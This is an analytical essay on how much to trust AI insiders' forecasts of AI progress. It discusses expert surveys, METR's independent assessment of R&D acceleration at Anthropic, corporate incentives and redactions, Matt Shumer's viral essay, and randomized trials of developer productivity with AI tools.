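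These figures are rough because there were only 45 pairs. The researchers' true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between about 35% and 63%, and the system's lead was seven pairs. The participants also judged short summaries, whereas in a laboratory they could have asked colleagues or run a quick trial. Published ideas have usually survived some testing, which removes the bad ones that an experienced person might spot at once. Publishing papers on language processing also differs from training the largest models. The result still counts somewhat against premise 3, because the participants' direct experience in the topics they judged gave them no visible advantage.

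Kahneman and Klein's conditions may explain this. The system's extra training consisted of 6,000 comparisons, each followed by the correct answer. Without that training, GPT-4.1 scored only about 51% on the wider test set. A researcher might see a few dozen clear comparisons a year, mostly months after forming an opinion about them. If this explanation is right, people get better at this kind of prediction by making many guesses and checking them, and research gives them few chances to do that.

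Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, followed up the AI half of the result. They trained a much smaller model on pairs they had collected separately, and it scored 67.5% on the test set from Wen and colleagues. This makes it less likely that the original system had exploited a quirk of its own training data. But the smaller model often gave superficial reasons for its choices, such as that one idea was more recent, even when the descriptions contained no dates. Newer published methods tend to beat older ones, so a model may do well partly by detecting which idea is newer, and that would be of little help in choosing between two new ideas. Mule and colleagues compared models only with other models, so their work adds no evidence about human experts.

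### Experts in AI research, not in forecasting

Surveys of AI researchers assume that the people closest to the technology have something useful to say about its future. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who ran the largest of these surveys in 2023, agree in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, but they warn that their respondents "are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". The respondents may lack general forecasting skill, and may know little about the non-technical influences on AI's progress.

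One of the survey's results gives this warning some support. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They asked some researchers for the year by which this had a 50% chance of happening, and others for its probability by certain fixed years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. Rephrasing the question doubled the estimate, so the researchers evidently had no stable estimate to report, whatever they knew about training models.

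A defender of model builders can reply that nobody else has a proven long-range record either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models and checked by human researchers, concludes that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration". ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so no ten-year forecast made since then has come due. A superforecaster who did well on elections and wars has not yet shown the same accuracy about AI in the 2030s, and neither has any economist or critic.

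The reply is fair, and it means we can't dismiss model builders in favour of another group by claiming that the other group has proved itself. But it doesn't show that premise 3 is true. If no group has shown that it can predict AI ten years ahead, it makes sense to be less sure of every such prediction, including those of model builders.

Model builders can still contribute to long-range questions by giving reasons. If a researcher says that a training method stops helping beyond a certain size, and shows the training runs, other people can judge the claim on the evidence by repeating the experiment or looking for a way around the limit. If the researcher says only that general AI will arrive in 2031, other people have nothing to check, and the researcher's years of training models make the prediction little more credible.

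## What laboratory staff know and what they stand to gain

Employees of the leading AI companies see results before anyone else, which should improve their predictions. Many also own shares in those companies, which may distort their predictions. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, a December 2024 essay by the Princeton researchers Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor in their newsletter, considers both points and advises journalists and policymakers to stop deferring to insiders about the future of technology. Willison called it the most insightful essay on AI he had seen in a long time.

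The essay responded to a sudden change of opinion in the industry. For years company leaders had said that models would keep improving as developers made them larger and trained them on more data. Then The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. Insiders began to say that progress would come from inference scaling, or letting a model do more computation while it answers. Narayanan and colleagues saw very little new information behind the change. If insiders could switch confidently from one story to another within a month, they were probably guessing like everybody else.

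The essay makes four claims against deference to insiders. Private information puts them at most a few months ahead. Universities have as much AI expertise as companies do. Most AI forecasts crudely extend a trend, which takes little technical skill. Insiders also have a commercial interest in what they say and a record of saying what serves that interest. Narayanan and colleagues note that industry leaders were too optimistic about self-driving cars for most of a decade, and suggest scoring insiders' predictions systematically.

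### What a few months' lead is worth

The estimate of a few months was based on the state of competition in 2024. Several companies were close to the frontier, and some released their models' weights and findings openly, so others would soon find out what any one company knew. Narayanan and colleagues considered such a lead minor for a three-year forecast.

Early access to models should help laboratory employees more with short forecasts than with long ones. According to the post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original work suggested that time horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, though only six data points supported that figure. If they double every four months, an employee who sees a model four months before the public sees one doubling early. Three years contain nine doublings, which would multiply the horizon by 512, and the employee has seen only the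 first. A different doubling time would not change the proportion of the period the employee has seen, since four months is always a ninth of three years. For a six-month forecast, the same employee has already seen two-thirds of the period.

This calculation assumes that everyone knows how fast horizons are growing. METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, which would multiply the horizon by about 35 in three years. The gap between 35 and 512 is much bigger than the factor of two from seeing one model early. So seeing a private result early helps a long-range forecaster little unless it shows that the rate has changed, in which case it could help a great deal.

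Progress can also come in jumps. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the gain between the two models on that index into about 2.9 doublings of the time horizon, from roughly 12 hours to 87. The conversion is rough, and nobody measured a horizon of 87 hours. If it is even approximately right, employees who used Mythos Preview before the announcement knew about much more progress than the half a doubling that two months would bring at the steady rate.

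### Results that outsiders learned later

Within days of the essay, on 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model with surprisingly large gains on very hard technical benchmarks. According to Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, headlines the next day in The New York Times, WIRED, The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg still suggested that progress was slowing. Anyone at OpenAI who had seen o3's scores knew that those headlines were out of date.

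Narayanan and colleagues avoided that mistake. They wrote that it was premature to declare the end of model scaling and that inference scaling could bring rapid gains in the short term. The o3 model was a product of inference scaling. They had reached a sound view from published evidence, without seeing the scores. The journalists went wrong partly because they had believed the insiders' latest story.

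In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave results for Model 2, which it had built but not released. As thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Model 2 seems to have finished training in July, so outsiders had its score within weeks, though they still could not try the model.

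Insiders sometimes hint that they know far more than this. Narayanan and colleagues recalled years of warnings along the lines of "if only you know what we know", and replied that when whistleblowers came forward, most of what they offered was speculation available to anyone. They made an exception for new facts about how OpenAI ran its safety processes. In 2024 it was hard to tell whether they were right about the rest, because no outsider had been able to examine a company's internal evidence at length.

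### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

That changed on 5 November 2026, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from the company using AI to do its own research.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time researchers inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts with long extracts that they also received benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training efficiency, computing power and staff numbers. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build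 better AI systems.) Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive. It did not pay METR, but it let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It stressed that this estimate was uncertain and said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main evidence it could publish was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

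METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On the simplest reading, a company moving at twice its old speed would, without AI, be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed. Part of the evidence, Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that the scores began to climb faster at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR doubted that they could have sustained it.

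Employees themselves described a far larger effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using the most capable internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

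METR had good reason to be careful. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* summarises a 2025 trial in which METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks done by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers thought afterwards that the tools had cut their working time by 20%, but the tools had increased it by 19%. Today's tools are much better, so the slowdown is weak evidence about Anthropic in 2026. The misjudgement is more relevant, because the programmers had just done the work themselves and still could not tell whether the tools had sped them up or slowed them down. That is a reason not to treat insiders' experience as a measurement.

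### What the private evidence changed

Besides the released models, METR had scores for three unreleased ones, which had finished training between July and October. thezvi argues that these scores make it untenable to say that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying rate had stayed the same, which was a reasonable reading of the released models alone. The scores raised the estimate only modestly, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model to 1.9. But they made Mythos part of a run of unusual models, which is much better evidence that the rate has changed than one such model would be.

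Some well-informed outsiders had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. According to Rodriguez, he now says he was seriously wrong. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

Outsiders had some clues. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, started from Anthropic's published figure that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of the job, so this does not mean they were doing eight times as much research. Even so, every standard economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could produce. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. A company's progress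 may also not speed up as much as its researchers' output, because experiments need chips as well as people. Kwa's calculation got the direction right but did not persuade other experts who had the same public data.

The essay's claim about private information has therefore held up in part. Insiders still see a model only weeks or months before the public does. But in 2026 they also had evidence about how fast models were improving, and over three years a change in that rate matters much more than seeing one model early. Narayanan and colleagues treated private information only as early news about the next model.

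### Objections to the estimate

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the index differently. As Rodriguez explains it, Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and larger runs tend to bring a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, Ord finds progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, but for a different reason. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, so that some of the later rise was catching up, or that Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, examined the discrepancy using public data. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but the analysis convinced him of it.

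Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the index was just the part Anthropic had allowed it to publish. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on unpublished evidence, so nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check it.

All these figures also come from tasks that are easy to mark, such as programming problems with a known answer. Work that is harder to specify may have sped up less. METR acknowledged this and said Anthropic's rate of progress before October 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make the recent rate look more impressive than it is. But further automation of research could make METR's estimate too low.

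### The redactions

Anthropic could remove anything non-public from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removals and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* says the removed material included estimates of acceleration in training, the division of progress between compute, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models and the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

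Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that explaining what was driving the speed-up would disclose commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public saw the conclusion but not the evidence for it.

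The danger McCandlish describes is real, but it also gives a company a convenient reason to keep its methods secret. Readers must trust METR's judgement much as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's. METR is easier to trust because it is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although it depends on them for access. Its staff also doubted at first that they would find a large acceleration, so the result is unlikely to reflect their hopes or expectations.

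METR had unusual access, but it says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. This supports the suspicion in the essay that insiders have no secret that would settle the argument. They have more evidence than outsiders, but they still have to make a judgement.

### Expertise outside the companies

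The dispute over METR's figure supports the essay's claim that forecasting by extrapolation needs little technical skill. A philosopher raised the most serious public objection, and an economist ran a useful independent check. Both had to think carefully about what a line on a graph could mean, but neither needed to know how to train a model.

To judge whether progress would continue, METR had to do more than extrapolate. It also had to ask whether Anthropic might run short of computing power, data or new ideas. It found no evidence of a serious obstacle in the next twelve months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as Anthropic's staff explained more. Two of the company's best-informed researchers met METR frequently during the assessment. Somebody working from a graph alone would have missed a good deal about the possible obstacles.

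Narayanan and colleagues gave no figures for their broad claim that universities have as much expertise as companies. The claim is reasonable for the theory of machine learning, but much less so for training the largest models, which few academics have done.

The essay's case is stronger for predictions about society. Narayanan and colleagues argued that business and social factors shape AI's course at least as much as technology does. The spread of self-driving cars, for example, has depended partly on whether the public will accept experiments on its roads. METR's findings inside Anthropic don't bear on such questions.

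### What staff stand to gain

Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public in November 2026, in what could be the largest such sale ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. IBTimes UK suggests that a valuation of $1.5 trillion could leave some early employees with more than $100 million each. The value of those shares depends on what investors expect AI to do, and people with a great deal of money at stake are publicly predicting what it will do.

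A chief executive's public forecast may influence investors directly, but an engineer's answer to an anonymous survey will not move the share price, so the engineer gains nothing by exaggerating. The engineer may still like to believe that the shares will be worth a fortune and that the long hours serve a historic purpose. Such beliefs can bias even a sincere answer, and anonymity would not remove that bias.

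Narayanan and colleagues used Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI, as their example. He was probably the best-known champion of scaling while he was at OpenAI, which needed to raise money for ever larger models. He then founded a smaller company, Safe Superintelligence, and in November 2024 he told Reuters that the age of scaling had given way to an age of "wonder and discovery". Narayanan and colleagues noted that a founder with much less capital has to persuade investors that capital is not everything.

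The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that money changed Sutskever's mind. Three leading companies had just run into trouble with larger models, and that might have changed an honest researcher's view. Self-interest is also too flexible an explanation. If he had kept praising scale, a critic could have said that he was protecting his reputation or helping to raise money for chips.

If Ord is right that a much larger training run produced part of Mythos's jump, scaling could still improve models more than the industry's new story implied. Readers who had accepted the insiders' change of opinion in late 2024 would then have been misled, whatever the motive for it.

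### A public report and a private one

A proper test for bias compares what a company says in public with what it believes in private, and METR was able to do that. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then it plans to have stronger protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its own AI development. In its August 2026 risk report, the company told the public AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

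The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall effect could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public sentence was literally true, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL reports that METR found the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

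METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the corresponding part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Shortly before a huge sale of shares, then, Anthropic made its technology sound slightly less impressive than its own figures suggested, which is the opposite of what people usually mean by hype. Self-interest could still explain this, because admitting that it had reached the threshold would have brought burdensome obligations. The company may also have simply been cautious, since it thought its estimate was probably too high. Rodriguez reports that by November, Anthropic had stated in its filing for the share sale that it had crossed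 the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models.

The essay's claim about commercial interest has held up, but a company has several interests at once, and they don't all favour bigger claims. Investors may reward a prediction of rapid progress, while the same prediction may create problems with regulators or under the company's own safety policy. A reader who discounts every insider's forecast by a fixed amount will sometimes correct in the wrong direction. It is better to ask how a particular statement would help or hurt the person making it. The same question applies to critics, who also have things to sell. One copy of the essay, for example, opens with an advertisement for its authors' book.

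### Who joins a laboratory

Bias can arise even if nobody's opinion changes, because people who expect AI to transform the world soon have a stronger reason to work at a company trying to build it.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally skilled researchers, of whom 200 expect general AI within ten years and 800 do not. If 40% of the believers and 10% of the doubters join a leading laboratory, it gains 80 of each. Half of the laboratory's staff are then believers, compared with a fifth of the profession, before any of them has seen a confidential result. A journalist who surveyed the laboratory might attribute the difference to inside knowledge, even though recruitment produced all of it.

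Life inside the company can then strengthen the difference. Narayanan and colleagues described insiders as living in a bubble and believing the hype they sell. Doubters may leave, while believers have colleagues who agree with them. To separate these effects from real learning, researchers would have to record people's forecasts before they joined and again a year or two later. A large shift among those who joined as doubters would be good evidence that they had learned something inside.

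METR's study comes closest to such a test. Its team initially expected little acceleration and changed its mind after seeing the internal data. The study involved only a few people and one company, but selection cannot easily explain the change, because the same people held both views.

### Warnings from inside

Some insiders say things that appear to harm their employers. NDTV reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had quit before his equity vested, warning that AI could kill all humans. Employees lose unvested equity when they leave, so quitting probably cost him money. People rarely give up money to express an opinion they don't hold, which makes his sincerity easy to believe.

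Sincerity is separate from accuracy. Coxon may have seen worrying results at Anthropic, or joined already worried about AI, as many safety researchers do. Employees who publish alarming risk estimates or sign open letters while keeping their jobs and shares take a smaller financial risk than he did, so their statements are weaker evidence even of sincerity. They may still be right, particularly if they describe what they have observed.

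On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Xataka suspected that he wanted to relieve finances that were becoming hard to balance. That suspicion is not absurd, because a general slowdown would spare a company from spending ever more to keep up with its rivals.

Critics reply more broadly that alarm is a form of advertising. A company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, and customers and investors pay for power. The linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the industry, objects to how news coverage presents people as experts. If a newspaper treats people as authorities on AI's dangers because they work at a laboratory, even a frightening story raises the laboratory's standing.

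The advertising explanation fits a chief executive preparing to sell shares much better than it fits someone who has resigned and given up equity. Even where it fits, it doesn't show that a warning is false. Amodei's essay attributed recent progress mainly to AI systems helping to build their successors. METR, which was already working inside Anthropic when he published it, independently concluded that this was probably the main cause of the company's acceleration. His warning may well have served Anthropic's interests, but the company's private data supported it on this point.

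## What product builders can judge

Product builders learn what a model's mistakes cost. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the airline's assistant handles 1,000 complaints a day. Human staff would cost $6 a complaint, or $6,000 a day, ignoring their own mistakes. The model costs 50 cents a complaint, or $500 a day, plus $100 for each complaint it settles wrongly. If it gets 3% wrong, the daily total is $3,500 and the assistant saves money. If it gets 6% wrong, the total is $6,500 and the airline would do better to keep its staff. The difference between 94% and 97% accuracy, which would look small in a benchmark table, decides whether this product is worth running.

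The airline's developers also learn which failures a better model would not fix. If many wrong answers come from out-of-date booking records, next year's model will give the same wrong answers. Developers also learn what customers pay for, since a company selling an AI tool can see who renews. This is hard to find out by asking. When METR (May 2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. Some offered more than their whole estimated wage, and METR treated the answers as weak evidence.

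Suppose a new model then cuts the assistant's error rate from 6% to 3%. The developers can measure the improvement precisely without knowing its cause. The laboratory may have trained a larger model, collected better examples of customer service, or let the model do more computation for each answer. Whether the rate is likely to halve again depends on the cause, but the developers cannot learn the cause, or what the laboratory is training now, by using the model. So when product builders predict future models, they are mostly extending a trend or repeating what laboratories have told them.

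### Matt Shumer's essay

Shumer is the co-founder and chief executive of OthersideAI, which makes the AI writing assistant HyperWrite. In February 2026, days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, he posted an essay of about 5,000 words on X, addressed to friends and family outside the industry. Fortune ran a shorter version on 11 February. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) compared the moment to February 2020, when few people foresaw what Covid would do to their lives.

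Shumer's main evidence was his own work. "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job," he wrote. He would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours, and come back to tens of thousands of lines of finished code. By then the AI had opened the app, clicked through its buttons and fixed what didn't work. When he tested the result, it was "usually perfect". A couple of months earlier, he had still been guiding the AI and editing its work.

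He then predicted that lawyers, accountants, doctors, consultants and others would soon have the same experience. He argued that AI is a general substitute for mental work and improves at everything at once, so no work done on a computer was safe in the medium term. His main example from outside programming was the managing partner of a large law firm, who told him that using AI was like having a team of associates available instantly. He took his timing from the people building the systems, who said one to five years, and from Dario Amodei, who had predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in that period.

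Shumer wrote that a few hundred researchers were shaping the future and that most people in AI, himself included, were "building on top of foundations we didn't lay". The marketing site SmarterX headlined its commentary *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million*, although Shumer does not work for a company that trains leading models. The longer version, *Something Big Is Happening*, described GPT-5.3 Codex as the first model "instrumental in creating itself", a claim that a customer cannot check.

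Wikipedia's article *Something Big Is Happening* puts the essay's reported views on X at more than 80 million. X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so far fewer people will have read all 5,000 words of it. Some readers liked the essay, including Siegler, who in *Love It If We Made It* called it a pretty good overview that ordinary people could discuss over dinner.

### Objections to the author

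Some critics argued that readers should not trust Shumer because of claims he made in 2024 about a language model called Reflection 70B. VentureBeat (2024) reported that he announced the model on 5 September and said he had made it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1. He called it the world's top open-source model and published benchmark results to support the claim, but other researchers could not reproduce the results.

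Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ran its own tests. VentureBeat reported that Reflection 70B scored the same as the older Llama 3 on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and well below Llama 3.1, the model it was supposed to improve on. Shumer replied that something had gone wrong when his company uploaded the weights. Artificial Analysis then tested a private version and found it impressive, though not as good as he had first claimed. Some people accused him of fraud. He apologised and said he had got ahead of himself, but did not fully explain the discrepancy. Glaive AI, which had supplied the training data, later published a post-mortem, VentureBeat also reported. The tests show that his published scores were unreliable, but not whether he was careless or dishonest.

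The Decoder (2024) concluded that such claims need careful, independent verification. This applies to the essay, because readers have only Shumer's word for his account of his coding. He published no code, list of tasks or count of failures. He also sells AI products, invests in the industry and used the essay to invite people to follow him on X for advice about new models.

His record matters much less where he cited public evidence. The longer essay relied on METR's measurements of time horizons, whose reliability doesn't depend on who cites them.

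### Objections to the evidence

Gary Marcus also objected to Shumer's record, but most of his reply, *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, was about evidence. He pointed out that Shumer had cited METR's time horizons without saying that they use a 50% success rate, or that the tasks are about coding. This is a strong objection, because a model that fails half the time on five-hour tasks is a long way from one that people can leave alone for four hours. Marcus also quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who found Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It had once replaced her app's correct recordings of English sounds with subtly wrong ones.

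Marcus conceded that people could now leave the newest systems to work with less supervision. But he worried that a system that is nearly always right may be more dangerous, because people stop checking it. He got this concern from a friend who is a skilled programmer.

*"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, by a teacher of executives who uses Claude Code heavily, accepted Shumer's description of his own work but disputed that the same would follow in other occupations. A program can be run and tested, so an AI system can often detect its own mistakes. A contract depends on what the client is trying to achieve, a diagnosis depends on an incomplete medical history, and neither comes with an automatic test. Even if AI could do such work, somebody would still have to accept liability for it and change how the office runs. Shumer's years of building software gave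 him no special knowledge of any of this. He mentioned some of these obstacles, but only as things that would give people more time.

In their Fortune reply, *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) granted that AI could complete long, complex tasks at record speed. They objected that comparing AI to a pandemic would frighten people and encourage legislators to restrict it. They also thought Shumer contradicted himself by claiming that a few people control the future and that anyone can now build an app. Both claims can be true, since the people who build apps do not choose what the next model will do. It is reasonable to argue about whether Shumer's essay was too gloomy, but that has little bearing on whether his predictions were accurate.

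### How his predictions had fared by autumn 2026

Shumer was right that progress had not hit a wall. METR's later findings at Anthropic are good evidence of that, at least for well-specified tasks.

He also extrapolated METR's trend to predict that AI would work independently for days within a year, weeks within two years and months within three. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he was praising, already had a time horizon of roughly 12 hours, or a day and a half of human work. Forecasting AI Futures estimates Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at about 87 hours, or eleven eight-hour days. If that rough conversion is anywhere near right, AI reached his two-year mark within months. But all these figures are for a 50% success rate, so they support him only on the generous reading that Marcus criticised.

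He was less accurate about reliability. He wrote that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, it would almost certainly do it near perfectly in six months, which meant August. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the software company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May, developers were still producing more, but the time spent reviewing their code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per change had all grown several times faster than their output. Even in September, Anthropic's engineers were spending more of their time directing Claude and reviewing its code. Some of that review may be caution, but it is hard to reconcile with near-perfect work.

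Shumer's description of his own week was also unusual for the time. In METR's survey, run between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. That is a large gain, but someone working at that speed is still doing much of the job. METR looked closely at seven people whose answers on at least two questions implied that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. It could inspect public results for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change.

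His prediction about other occupations is harder to judge. He wrote that the capability for "massive disruption" could arrive by the end of 2026, but never said what would count. The one-to-five-year period for jobs has barely begun.

### Programmers' estimates of their own speed

Marcus's other complaint was that Shumer had ignored METR's 2025 trial, in which programmers misjudged their own speed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

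Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. AI was then allowed or forbidden at random for each task. Because the developers defined the tasks before knowing which ones would allow AI, they could not make it look good by choosing easier tasks for it. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, then leading models. The tasks took two hours each on average.

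Becker and colleagues also described the experiment to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at leading laboratories, and paid them more for better predictions. The table converts everyone's answers into the number of minutes a task would take with AI if it took 100 minutes without it.

| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
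| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

Every group predicted the wrong direction. The machine-learning experts were further off than the developers, so knowing how models work didn't help here. After months of working both ways, the developers had hardly changed their minds.

The developers reported their own working times, but screen recordings showed nearly the same slowdown. The recordings also showed that, with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

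The programmers still predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest. They could also tell where AI would help more, and it did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected the biggest gains. But they misjudged the overall effect, likely because they lacked feedback, a problem Kahneman and Klein warned about. A programmer who finishes a bug fix with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it. A product builder who says that AI is better at one job than another is probably worth believing, but a claim like "AI has made me twice as fast" needs a measurement to support it.

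The trial does not refute Shumer. Becker and colleagues warned that their result came from programmers working on large, old projects they knew extremely well, and said it was compatible with big gains on small, new ones. Shumer was building apps from scratch, with models a year newer than the trial's. Still, the trial is a reason to want evidence beyond a daily user's own account.

### When programmers would no longer work without AI

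METR (February 2026) tried to update the result with a second experiment. Starting in August 2025, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. When AI was allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

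METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because the study lacked the people and tasks that would have shown it. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. It concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but called its data "very weak evidence" for how much more.

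A later reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated speed-ups of 5% to 25% for different kinds of task and developer, compared with about 6% overall. The range shows how much the overall result could depend on which developers stayed out of the experiment. But the reanalysis deliberately favoured high values to explore that possibility, so the 25% figure is not a best guess.

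The refusals do not prove that AI saves time. One developer compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers in the first trial said that AI made their work less effortful, and people may pay for comfort as well as speed. A product builder can tell from renewed subscriptions that customers want the product, but those customers may still be wrong about how much time it saves.

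Output is a poor guide for a related reason. Someone can use AI to build a dashboard in an afternoon instead of a week and still have had little need for it. Epoch AI estimated how long engineers would have needed to reproduce, without AI, work done with OpenAI's Codex. It treated the estimate as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else. METR tried to allow for this by asking survey respondents about the value of their work as well as its speed. Depending on the wording, the median respondent said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, well short of the threefold gain in speed.

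Those answers are also self-reports, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Respondents thought that in March 2025, during the months of the first trial, AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable. The trial involved different people doing different work, so both results could be correct, but it is a good reason not to take the 1.3 at face value.

### The certainty trough

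In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of how engineers learned to guide nuclear missiles, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie offered a general account of why enthusiastic users can be surer of a technology than the people who make it. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he called it an oversimplification to expect confidence to rise steadily with closeness to a technology, so that its makers trust it most and strangers fear it.

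He drew a graph of uncertainty against distance from the making of the technology. The makers are quite uncertain, because they know about the awkward test results and the assumptions behind the published figures. Opponents and people committed to a rival technology are uncertain because they distrust the whole enterprise. Between them are people who are committed to the technology and use or promote it, but have not seen how the evidence for it was produced. They are the least uncertain, and the trough is the dip they form in the curve.

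Shumer fits the middle of the graph. He was committed to AI, used it every day and had not seen how it was made, and he wrote that the debate about whether progress was slowing was "over". By contrast, when METR asked Anthropic's researchers about their company's acceleration, they were unsure how to combine the evidence. METR's survey also found that people who used AI more reported larger gains, but this may be partly because people who gain more from a tool have good reason to use it more.

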